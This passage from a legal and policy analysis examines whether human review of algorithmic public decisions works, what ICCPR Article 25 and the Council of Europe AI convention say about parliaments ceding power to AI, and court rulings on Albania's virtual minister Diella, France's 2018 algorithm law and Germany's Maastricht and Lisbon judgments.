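The tool gave a score without recommending what to do, so there are no overrides to count. But the teams did not follow it mechanically. They investigated about 30% of reports, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to get a visit than children with low ones, with or without the tool. This can make sense, because a child with a long history gets a high score even when another visit may achieve little, for example if an investigator visited last month and the new report is minor.

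Instead, the tool seems to have helped the teams make better use of other information when choosing which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. In their notes, the teams mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the family's history ready let workers focus more on the current allegation.

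They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Workers without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the score seems to have corrected this. That result is tentative because the trial included only 170 Black children.

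The trial randomly gave software to people who were already making the decisions, whereas Article 22 and the AI Act add people to decisions that software could make, so only the simulation directly addresses the legal question. Its result on children's health was inconclusive. The trial's main finding is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combined them. The trial is still good evidence that experienced staff can use a score without simply deferring to it.

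### Why errors get through

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the first, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a benefits official suspends payments to a claimant with a high score even though the supposedly missing payslip is in the file. In the second, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. Green reports that the bias persists even after training and instructions to verify the system's output.

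A system that is usually right is especially hard to review. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overrules 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors and leaves 58 in total. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and overrules a share *f* of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. This reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If better software made only 10 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer still corrected 60% of them, the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

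Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of over a hundred studies which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was the stronger of the two and improved it where the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. The survey compares each combination with the stronger of the two, so a better model raises the standard. The combination can fall further short of that standard while making fewer mistakes than before.

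Time pressure probably makes reviewers more likely to agree with the software, since agreeing takes a second and disagreeing means reading the file. Fear of blame can have the same effect. If a social worker leaves a child with a score of 20 at home and the child is hurt, the score will be in the record. The Colorado workers faced no professional penalty for not using the tool, which may be part of why they used it sensibly. But fear of blame can also lead people to override the software. Judges may face public anger if a defendant they release is charged again, but usually face none for a needless detention, which could help explain why they overrode so many recommendations for release.

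Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Green cites research going back to 1983 on how automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's abilities. During work on the AI Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people miss opportunities to gain experience. The Colorado trial could not show much about this because its workers stayed in practice by deciding the control group's cases without a score. When the trial ended, the tool became available for every new report.

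Both the Mechanical Turk experiments and the Colorado trial used software that produces a number. A language model that drafts a refusal letter also gives reasons in fluent prose, and the findings on explanations suggest that this could make a wrong refusal more persuasive. The survey cited by Wilson and colleagues found that working together helped people and AI on creative tasks but hurt them on decisions. Drafting a refusal involves both, so an official could improve the wording of every letter without questioning whether the claimant should have been refused.

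### When review works better

Defenders of human review can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from badly arranged review. Comparing the experiments supports them on one point, that reviewers need information the software lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, whereas the Mechanical Turk participants had almost no information of their own. Grimon and Mills note that the agency deliberately kept the tool's inputs narrow, and think this may have been essential. Nobody randomised this feature, and the two settings differ in many other ways, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a benefits official should telephone the claimant. Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam case apparently did not telephone drivers.

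Reviewers might also do better if they reached their own view before seeing the system's output. Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form a judgment separately from the system or through it. Green and Chen tested an arrangement called "Update", in which people revised a prediction they had already made. According to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Update produced the smallest racial disparity of the arrangements they tried, but did not eliminate it. Update also saves an agency hardly any labour, because an official has to decide every case before looking at the score, so the agencies that automate to cut costs are the least likely to adopt it.

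The evidence that more time improves review is suggestive at best. In Colorado, the tool's benefits were concentrated in cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes, about a quarter of the total. But the teams spent longer on difficult cases, and the tool may have helped because those cases were difficult. An agency would have to vary review time at random to test this.

A reviewer cannot correct a decision without the authority to change it. Few officials have more authority over a decision than American judges, yet the judges' record shows that authority is not enough.

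The case for measuring reviewers on the errors they catch rests mainly on common sense, since neither the Mechanical Turk experiments nor the Colorado trial tested it. Green and Chen's participants earned more for accurate predictions and still did worse than the model, so a small payment is evidently not enough. An agency also needs to know which decisions were wrong. The Colorado trial used hospital records for this, which the agency did not produce and the teams could not see. Without such records, an agency could add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers find. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithms in college advising, recommends recording how advisers interpret and act on recommendations, and assigning advisers to students at random to separate the effect of their judgment from that of the tool.

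The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software is a much worse measure, although regulators' guidance sometimes treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An official who feels obliged to overrule the software in 5% of cases to look independent will replace some correct decisions with wrong ones. Green argues that if officials have to overrule a system often, the agency should repair it or stop using it. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. This seems a better rule than a general requirement for a reviewer, because agencies would have to test whether their reviewers can do the job.

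### Catching errors and holding power

Accuracy is one reason to keep a person in the process. Another is that officials who must sign each suspension can stop an unjust policy by refusing. Suppose a new city government orders the benefits agency to suspend payments in districts that voted against it. An official who has agreed with the software in 999 of 1,000 cases might still refuse to sign, since agreement in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how someone would respond to an unlawful order.

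A mayor who expects officials to refuse an order may never give it. The experiments on accuracy do not test for this effect, and it might not appear in an agency's records because there would be no order to record. Baum and Laux make a related point about a supervisor who watches and does not intervene. The supervisor has no effect on a sound decision but would have changed a defective one.

Officials' power to refuse still depends on some ability to catch errors. If the mayor has the scoring rules quietly changed instead of issuing an order, officials who have stopped reading the files will sign the suspensions without noticing. The power to refuse also requires protection that has little to do with accuracy, such as job security for those who use it.

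A signature can also give the claimant someone to hold responsible. Green warns that this often protects the managers who chose the software by moving blame to junior staff who had little control over it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Managers who give an official ten seconds per case should answer for the result, because the official cannot fairly do so at that pace.

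An agency that cares only about accuracy would have good reason to dismiss reviewers whose changes make decisions worse, but those reviewers might be the only people who could refuse the mayor's order.

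## The right to take part in public affairs under ICCPR Article 25

Article 25 of the ICCPR protects voters' ability to replace the politicians behind an unlawful order. This adds to the check provided by officials who can refuse the order, but it works only if the politicians really govern. Article 25 also covers public decisions that are mostly outside Article 22 of the GDPR and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, such as a ministry's use of AI to plan a budget or choose which hospitals to close.

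The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) has been in force since 1976. In the text that Election Access' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* reproduces, Article 25 gives every citizen three rights, without discrimination or unreasonable restrictions:

- to take part in "the conduct of public affairs", either in person or through representatives whom citizens freely choose;
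- to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections, with universal and equal suffrage and a secret ballot;
- to have access to their country's public service "on general terms of equality".

### Representatives who govern in fact

The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors how states apply the Covenant. It also publishes general comments. EODS's *chapter 1 the right to participation*, part of a compendium of election standards, describes a general comment as a treaty body's interpretation of particular provisions. The Committee's comment on Article 25 is *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996).

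The Committee reads "the conduct of public affairs" broadly, to cover legislative, executive and administrative power, and the making and carrying out of policy at every level from local to international. A national budget, a hospital closure plan and a city's rules on housing benefit all count as public affairs. Unlike the right in GDPR Article 22, this right does not depend on a decision about a particular person.

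Paragraph 7 of the General Comment matters most for AI. Where citizens take part through representatives, the Committee reads Article 25 as implying that those representatives "do in fact exercise governmental power" and are accountable for it through elections. The most obvious breach would be a parliament that meets and votes while an army makes the real decisions. Even if every citizen could vote and officials counted the ballots honestly, the result would not affect who governs.

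A parliament could reach a similar position with AI, without any coup. Suppose a finance ministry starts using an AI system to prepare the annual budget. In the first year, ministers choose the priorities, the system produces several drafts, and members of parliament debate and amend them. Ten years later, the ministry has dismissed most of its economists. The system now produces a single budget with thousands of interlocking items, and members have learned that amending one item causes unpredictable problems elsewhere, so they pass the whole budget in an afternoon. Elections still take place on time, but whichever party wins will pass much the same budget.

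This looks like a breach on the Committee's reading, because the members vote but do not in fact exercise governmental power, and voters who remove them cannot change the policy. The breach need not be intentional, because the General Comment requires states to take whatever measures are necessary to give citizens an effective opportunity to use their rights. A state that let its parliament become a formality could therefore still be responsible.

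The General Comment does not mention software, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference also depends on a requirement that the Committee found implicit in the treaty, and a government could dispute that reading. But the requirement is hard to reject, because a right to choose representatives would mean very little if the representatives were not required to have any power.

### Marshall v Canada

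A government accused of such a breach would probably rely on *Marshall v Canada*. In the 1980s Canada held several constitutional conferences on the rights of its Indigenous peoples. Normally only elected federal and provincial leaders attended such conferences, but for these the prime minister also invited four national associations to represent about 600 Indigenous groups. The Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of eastern North America, asked for their own seat and did not get one. They had not chosen the association that was supposed to represent them, and it did not pass on their proposals.

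In 1986, three Mi'kmaq leaders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Canada had denied them a seat at constitutional conferences on Aboriginal rights. In *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), the Committee agreed that the conferences were part of the conduct of public affairs but found no violation of Article 25. The article does not let each citizen choose between taking part directly and leaving matters to representatives. The state's legal and constitutional system provides for the form of participation, and even a group directly affected by a decision has no unconditional right to choose it.

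The ruling makes it very hard to claim a right to have a public decision made in a particular way. For example, a patient could not insist that a committee of doctors, rather than software, choose which hospitals to close just because she would prefer it. The state could reply that its constitution leaves the matter to the health ministry, and that the ministry has chosen to use software.

However, the Committee also wrote that in a democratic state the conduct of public affairs "is the task" of representatives whom the people have elected and public officials appointed in accordance with the law. Software belongs to neither group. This supports the case against wide delegation to AI, because the state's freedom to choose the form of participation is then subject to a limit on who may govern. It would be risky to rely heavily on the sentence, though, because the Committee was explaining why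 the Mi'kmaq had no right to a seat and had no reason to think about machines.

### Dependence on officials and dependence on machines

Unlike the universal right to a human decision that some reformers now propose, Article 25 does not use the word "human". Its drafters had little need for it, because only people could be citizens, stand for election or join the public service. The article therefore probably rules out an AI system as a member of parliament, but it does not prevent a human member from following an AI system's advice.

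Delegation is also normal. Ministers sign decisions that their officials prepared, few legislators read every clause of a tax bill, and independent central banks set interest rates without asking ministers. If Article 25 required representatives to make every decision themselves, nearly every state would breach it.

The comparison with central banks suggests that some delegation to AI should be acceptable. A parliament usually sets a central bank's task by law, can question its governor and can change the law if it dislikes the results. If a city council similarly let an AI system adjust the charge for driving into the city centre, within a range it had fixed, the councillors would still control the policy. It is difficult to see why Article 25 should treat this differently from giving the job to a transport official.

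A broader handover is different partly because it can leave ministers without other sources of advice. A minister who distrusts the treasury's forecast can ask another department or a university. Officials also disagree with each other, complain to journalists and sometimes resign. If every ministry relies on the same system, and the people who could have prepared a different budget have lost their jobs or their skills, the minister has nobody else to ask. A government could reduce this danger by buying systems from several suppliers and using one to check another's work. But the systems might share the same mistakes, and somebody would still need enough knowledge to judge between them.

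The third right in Article 25, equal access to public service, points to another difference between civil servants and software. When elected politicians delegate decisions to civil servants, the power stays with citizens, in posts for which other citizens can apply. When software replaces those officials, citizens no longer exercise that power. The General Comment adds that appointment on merit and secure tenure keep officials free from political pressure, and an official would need the same freedom to refuse a mayor's unlawful order. However, the right supports only part of the argument for human control, because it guarantees fair access to existing posts without obliging a state to keep them.

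The best test of representatives' power is probably whether they could reject the AI system's proposal, adopt another and still run the country. A parliament that accepts the system's budget every year may still be exercising power if its staff could prepare a different one in a few months. But the vote is a formality if nobody else can draw up a budget and rejecting the system's would leave pensions unpaid.

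Extreme dependence on officials would also fail this test, because a civil service that could block any policy it disliked would leave elected politicians without power. On this reading, Article 25 has no special rule against machines. AI matters because it could make such dependence easier to enter and harder to reverse, since a government can recruit new officials more easily than it can rebuild a profession that has disappeared.

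The test is hard to apply to gradual change. No single software purchase or job cut would cross the threshold, and a government could say every year that parliament was still free to reject the budget. It would help to know whether parliament had ever tried to reject one, or had kept and rehearsed a way of preparing a budget without the system.

The legal basis for handing public power to software also matters. According to the General Comment, the constitution and other laws should establish how a state allocates its powers. A council that votes to let software set a charge within limits meets this standard better than a ministry that quietly starts following a system no law mentions. But a law cannot be enough in every case, because parliament could then give away all its powers in one act. Constitutional courts in Albania, France and Germany have considered under their own constitutions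 when public power can be handed over.

European politicians have recently made a similar distinction between assistance and replacement. In November 2026 the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, told its members that AI could help them draft amendments but they had to remain personally responsible for legislative decisions (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Later that month the Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It states that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes, and it does not interpret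 the Covenant.

Personal responsibility is also a weaker standard than the one in the General Comment. A member who signs an amendment without understanding it is responsible for it because voters can punish her at the next election, but the Committee requires representatives to hold power as well as answer for it. In the budget example, voters could punish every member of parliament and still get the same budget.

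### Giving up the right

Voters cannot waive the secrecy of their ballots under Article 25. General Comment No. 25 requires states to protect voters from any pressure to reveal how they voted, and paragraph 20 adds that "waiver of these rights is incompatible with article 25". By contrast, a borrower can give up the main protection of GDPR Article 22 by explicitly consenting to an automated decision.

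The Committee does not explain why it bars voters from waiving ballot secrecy, but an obvious reason is that one person's waiver would weaken the protection of people who keep their votes secret. If some employees could choose to show their employer how they had voted, the employer could treat everyone else's silence as a sign that they had voted the wrong way. Bank customers who each accept automated lending create a comparable problem.

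The rule concerns only secrecy, and the General Comment does not extend it to the whole of Article 25. People may also choose not to use the right on a particular day, for example by staying at home on election day where the law allows it.

A harder case is an electorate that votes to hand power to an AI system. The General Comment treats a referendum as a form of direct participation, so a government could argue that citizens exercised their Article 25 right by approving the handover. This argument might work if parliament could take the power back by an ordinary vote, but it would be much less convincing if the handover were permanent. The Committee requires elections at reasonable intervals so that the government's authority "continues to be based on the free expression of the will of electors", and a referendum in 2030 cannot express the will of people voting in 2040. The General Comment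 also rules out reading Article 25 as validating acts aimed at destroying Covenant rights.

Citizens could also lose influence if software shaped how they vote, even if elected politicians made every decision themselves. The Committee states that voters should be able to form opinions independently, without "manipulative interference of any kind". A government that used AI to manipulate voters could therefore breach Article 25.

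### Who can complain, and about whom

Most rights in the Covenant protect everyone within a state's territory and jurisdiction, but Article 25 protects only citizens. A foreign resident whose housing benefit stops because of a risk score can use Article 22 of the GDPR if its conditions are met, but she cannot use Article 25 to object that the city's elected councillors have lost control of benefits policy, even if she has paid taxes there for twenty years.

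The Covenant places its duties on states. If a government comes to depend on one company's AI system, Article 25 might require the government to reduce that dependence, but it gives citizens no claim against the company. Article 25 also does not cover private economic power, because the Committee defines the conduct of public affairs in terms of political power. It therefore does not apply to banks that replace their loan officers with software or companies that let software choose their investments.

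Article 25 leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It protects voting, standing for election, access to public service and influence through public debate, but it does not require the state to keep depending on its people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state funded by taxes on automated companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens, yet it could comply fully with Article 25 as long as its parliament continued to make the decisions.

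A citizen can complain to the Human Rights Committee only against a state that has joined a separate treaty, the Covenant's first Optional Protocol. The United States has joined the Covenant but not this protocol, and China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. Therefore, no one can use this procedure against either of the two countries where companies develop most of the leading AI systems.

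Complainants must normally try the national courts first, and they must claim to be victims personally, so they cannot ask the Committee to review a law in the abstract. In 1981, for example, the Committee decided a complaint by 20 women in Mauritius about laws that made it harder for foreign husbands than for foreign wives to live there. It found violations in the cases of the three women who were married to foreigners, but did not accept that the laws had affected the other 17, who were unmarried.

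A voter's complaint that AI had taken over the national budget would not necessarily fail just because every other citizen shared the harm. The Committee considered the Mi'kmaq leaders' claim on its merits although the exclusion affected their whole people. But those leaders had asked for particular seats and failed to get them, and a voter would have to point to something equally definite. A member of parliament might be in a better position if, for instance, the finance ministry had refused to tell her how the system set its priorities, because she would have lost a power that voters gave her personally.

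Even a successful complaint ends in "views", which do not bind a state as a court's judgment would. States sometimes act on them anyway. In 1983, for example, Mauritius told the Committee that it had changed its laws. The procedure is also slow, and the problem may get harder to reverse every year. The Committee took nearly six years to decide *Marshall*, and Donald Marshall, the grand chief who brought the case with two others, died three months before the decision.

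The Committee can also act without a victim, because States must report to it on how they apply the Covenant. The General Comment lists what they should explain about elections and access to the public service. The Committee could ask governments which public decisions they had delegated to AI, and whether their parliaments could still reverse them. Such questions would suit a gradual change better than an individual complaint does, although the Committee could only make recommendations.

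### The right of peoples to self-determination

Article 1 of the Covenant comes closer to collective human control because it gives peoples the right to determine their political status and to pursue their economic, social and cultural development freely. The General Comment contrasts this with Article 25, which gives individuals a right to take part in the processes of government. Article 1 also covers the economy, which Article 25 largely leaves out.

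But a people cannot enforce Article 1 through the complaints procedure. The University of Saskatchewan's *Documentary History of A.D. v. Canada, Communication No. 78/1980* records that Alexander Denny, another Mi'kmaq leader, first complained in 1980 that Canada had denied his people self-determination. The Committee refused to consider the complaint because he had not proved that he was authorised to represent them. The 1986 complaint also began as a claim under Article 1, but before deciding it, the Committee held in another case that nobody can bring such a claim under the Optional Protocol. The Mi'kmaq could therefore proceed only on the individual right in Article 25, and they lost.

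If a people lost control of its government to software, Article 1 would fit the loss better than Article 25, but the people would have no way to complain about the breach. Individual citizens could complain under Article 25, but each would have to present the loss as an injury to herself.

Article 1 gives peoples the right to choose their form of government. It might not count against the handover to AI, because a government could claim that its people had chosen this. But peoples must determine their status freely, which arguably means they have to remain able to choose again.

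### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A newer treaty directly addresses the effect of AI on democracy. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature that September. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". States must also try to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

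In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) bases democracy on two assumptions about individuals: that they have agency, meaning they can form an opinion and act on it, and that they have influence, the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". Gradual disempowerment would threaten something very close to this influence. The report also lists effective oversight of the executive among the things states may wish to protect.

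Article 5 applies less clearly to a gradual loss of power. Its ban on using AI "to undermine" institutions most naturally covers someone who means harm, such as a foreign agency that spreads faked videos before an election. A finance ministry that wants a better budget is not trying to undermine parliament. But the article's reference to the effectiveness of institutions supports a broader reading, because a parliament that can no longer change the budget is not effective, whatever the ministry intended. The explanatory report would support that argument, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

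The convention's duties are also fairly weak. States must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can argue that its existing laws are enough. They must consider whether to ban uses of AI that they find incompatible with democracy, but they don't have to ban them. According to the explanatory report, the convention is not intended to create new human rights. Its supervisory body, a conference of the participating states, can make recommendations but is not a court.

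The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, which would include a company that runs a ministry's budget system. Each state must also address the risks from other companies but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to them, while the EU intends to do so through the AI Act. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence falls outside it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects such exemptions, especially the one for most private companies, to limit the convention's effect.

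The convention has not yet come into force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, at a Council of Europe (2026) ministerial session in Moldova. Because the EU is not a member state, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

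Signing has some legal effect, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it. But governments can already take credit for supporting the convention without having to carry out its detailed duties. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls this "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

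In June 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a resolution urging governments to ratify. Its rapporteur's report, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), calls the replacement of elected representatives by a conscious "super AI" only a hypothesis for now, and gives priority to harm that existing systems already cause, such as disinformation. That order is reasonable for those two dangers, but it leaves out the danger in the General Comment, that a parliament can stop exercising power in fact while its members keep their seats. The software they depend on need not be conscious or smarter than they are for this to happen.

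## Constitutional courts on handing over public power: Albania, France and Germany

Unlike the Human Rights Committee, a national constitutional court can annul a law or decree that gives public power away. In 2026 Albania's court considered a software "minister", and in 2018 France's Constitutional Council considered a law that lets public bodies decide cases by algorithm alone. The German judgments of 1993 and 2009 concern powers that parliament transferred to the European Union, not AI, but they explain most fully how a single citizen can object when a parliament gives its powers away.

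### Albania's virtual minister

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, its website for documents and public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the software, whose avatar wears traditional dress, as a minister in his new cabinet. Associated Press' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that Microsoft helped with the project. Diella was to handle public procurement, in which the state awards contracts to companies. According to the newspaper Dawn, Rama promised that Diella would decide all public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

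*В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella. The software appears only in two decrees, the one appointing Rama as prime minister and the one appointing his cabinet. Both make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. When Diella addressed parliament in a video, Rama gave it the floor during his own speaking time, explaining that the decree had made it part of his responsibilities, according to the news site Koha in *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

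It is unclear what Diella decides in practice. The Constitutional Court later described it as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and preventing unlawful conduct, which suggests that it helps the officials who award contracts. But the Court did not rule on the merits, so it had little reason to check this description against actual tenders. Radio Nacional (2026) and 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) report the Court's reasons at length, and neither mentions a contract that Diella has awarded. Rama's promise shows only what he intended. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that the project later faced lawsuits and corruption investigations involving its creators.

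### Why the Albanian challenge failed

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. They also said the president had ignored the rules for appointing ministers. The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

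The Albanian Constitutional Court can review a general rule in the abstract, before it has harmed anyone. But it found that the passages about Diella were not general rules, because they addressed one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create any new power or state body. This reasoning is a little circular, because the opposition had complained that the president was trying to create a ministry by decree. On the Court's approach, a decree that lacks the legal force to do what it appears to do is safe from abstract review.

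The Court can also settle disputes between state institutions over their powers. One fifth of the members of parliament could not start such a case here, because they had not identified any power of theirs that the president had infringed. If he had infringed any powers, they were those of the prime minister, the cabinet or parliament as a whole. Rama was unlikely to object to his own project, and his party controlled parliament, so the institutions that might have had standing did not want to bring a case.

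The remaining question was whether Diella met the requirements for a minister, and the Court replied that nobody had appointed it as one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges as calling the virtual minister a program that is not a real person and cannot act independently. The rules on who may hold office therefore did not apply to it. The judges added that it was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

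Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) points out that Diella stays in place. However, the broadcaster ATV stressed in October that the Court had not confirmed the appointment as constitutional.

### A tool cannot hold a public power

The Court dismissed the case but also explained how public bodies may use AI. Public powers belong to the bodies and officials that receive them from the constitution and the law. 24 Ore quotes the Court as saying that using a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" such a power. Whoever holds the power also remains responsible for everything done through the system and cannot blame the technology.

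The judges also required a clear and foreseeable legal basis, especially where a system's results may affect people's rights, as well as human oversight and protection against discrimination. It must be possible to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. In December 2025, however, the Albanian Helsinki Committee (a human rights organisation) and the research centre SCiDEV found that public use of AI in Albania was growing fast without a complete legal framework (KShH and SCiDEV (2025)).

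These statements could matter in a later case. Suppose Diella chose the winner of a road-building contract and no official considered the bids. A losing company could argue that the award was invalid because nobody with the legal power to award the contract had done so. The company would have a concrete injury, which the members of parliament lacked. It could not rely on a right like Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects only natural persons.

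It is uncertain how much weight a judge would give the statements, because the Court did not need them to dismiss the request. Radio Nacional reports that one judge agreed with the result but wrote separately to object to the breadth of the reasoning. He thought it was enough to find that the decrees contained no general rule. In his view, the applicants had not asked the Court to settle a dispute over powers or examine anyone's eligibility, and answering those questions anyway might prevent others from bringing them later. This worry seems fair, particularly about eligibility, because the Court may now consider the matter closed even if a better-placed applicant raises it.

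Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the provisions down, because the office of minister requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration work, and was not just a political choice or a matter of image.

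The majority and the dissenters agree that software cannot exercise a minister's office, but they disagree about whether a decree that uses the title already breaks the constitution. The dissenters are right that the title can mislead people about who is in charge, although the majority made clear that Rama is. But a victory for the opposition would have changed the title and perhaps nothing else, because procurement officials could have kept using the same software under another name and accepting whatever it recommended.

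### France allows algorithms to decide, with conditions

In 2018 France's parliament amended the country's 1978 data protection law to fit the GDPR. It used the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by national law to let public bodies make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, provided they used no sensitive data, told people about the algorithm and allowed them to appeal within the administration.

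A group of senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that an administration that relied on an algorithm alone would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They also argued that if an algorithm could learn and revise its own rules, officials would not know which rules had produced a decision, and the government would have abandoned its power to make regulations to a machine. Article 21 of the French constitution gives that power to the prime minister.

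In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision. It reasoned that the law let an administration use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria it had defined in advance. Because the law did not permit decisions without a legal basis or under rules other than those in force, the Conseil found that the government had not abandoned any of its power. For example, if a regulation fixes the formula for a student grant based on family income and distance from home, the software that calculates the grant has no more power than an official's pocket calculator.

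The Council then described the safeguards in some detail:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If an agency cannot reveal how the algorithm works without harming a secret that the law protects, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it answers. In court, the judge can require the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.
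- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.

The first of these is stricter than it looks. If a tax agency refused to explain how its software detects fraud because fraudsters would adapt, it could still use the software to choose whom to investigate, but a person would have to make any decision that followed.

### Algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In the best-known part of the ruling, the Conseil constitutionnel held that an agency cannot base a decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the agency. The agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case.

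The duty to explain came from parliament. The stated aim of an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale was to stop the administration from making automatic decisions with algorithms it no longer controlled and could not explain, such as deep learning. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, trains a large network of numerical weights on examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules.

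The Council's wording does not ban such systems outright. If an agency trained a model once, tested and approved it, and then left it unchanged, the model would not be revising its own rules. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model treated a particular applicant, and it would be hard to call millions of weights produced by training "rules and criteria" that officials had defined in advance. A deep learning system would therefore probably fail as the sole basis for refusing a grant, even if it never changed after approval. There is a good case for this reading, although it combines two paragraphs of the decision that the Council did not expressly combine.

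The French rule comes closer to protecting human control than the GDPR's right to an explanation does, because it requires the agency itself to understand its software's decisions. An agency that does not know why its software refused someone breaks the rule even if that person never asks. The agency must keep staff who can follow what the system does, or stop using it to make decisions.

All of this applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so under the Council's reasoning the bar on uncontrolled learning no longer applies if an official takes part. A report on the French government's information site Vie publique raises doubts about how substantial the human role is in decisions that an administration describes as only "partially automated". It mentions complaints about Affelnet, the procedure that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools.

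University admissions raised a similar problem in 2020. The students' union UNEF challenged a law that limited access to the algorithms universities use to examine applications, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC* (2020). The Council upheld the law, on the understanding that each university would publish its criteria afterwards and say how far it had used algorithms. It noted that an algorithm could not be the only basis for these decisions, because an academic committee had to assess the applicants. A committee with 5,000 applications and a ranked list might meet that requirement while reading very few of the applications.

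### The German voter's complaint

The German cases began with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the European Union. Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the treaty violated his right to vote. He argued that so many decisions would move to Europe that the Bundestag, the parliament he helped to elect, would have too little left to decide.

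Article 38(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees general, direct, free, equal and secret elections to the Bundestag, but does not mention the Bundestag's powers. In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, the Court nevertheless accepted that a transfer of powers could violate the article if it left voters electing a Bundestag with too little power. The Court found that the treaty left the Bundestag enough, so Brunner lost, but any German voter could now bring a complaint on this ground.

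The Court developed this reasoning in its June 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU further powers. According to a summary on the Bundestag's website, the Court drew on its 1993 decision and treated the right to vote as a guarantee of democratic self-determination. *The Constitution Says Yes But to the Lisbon Treaty* notes that the judges went further and based the right to take part in public authority on human dignity, which the Basic Law places above everything else.

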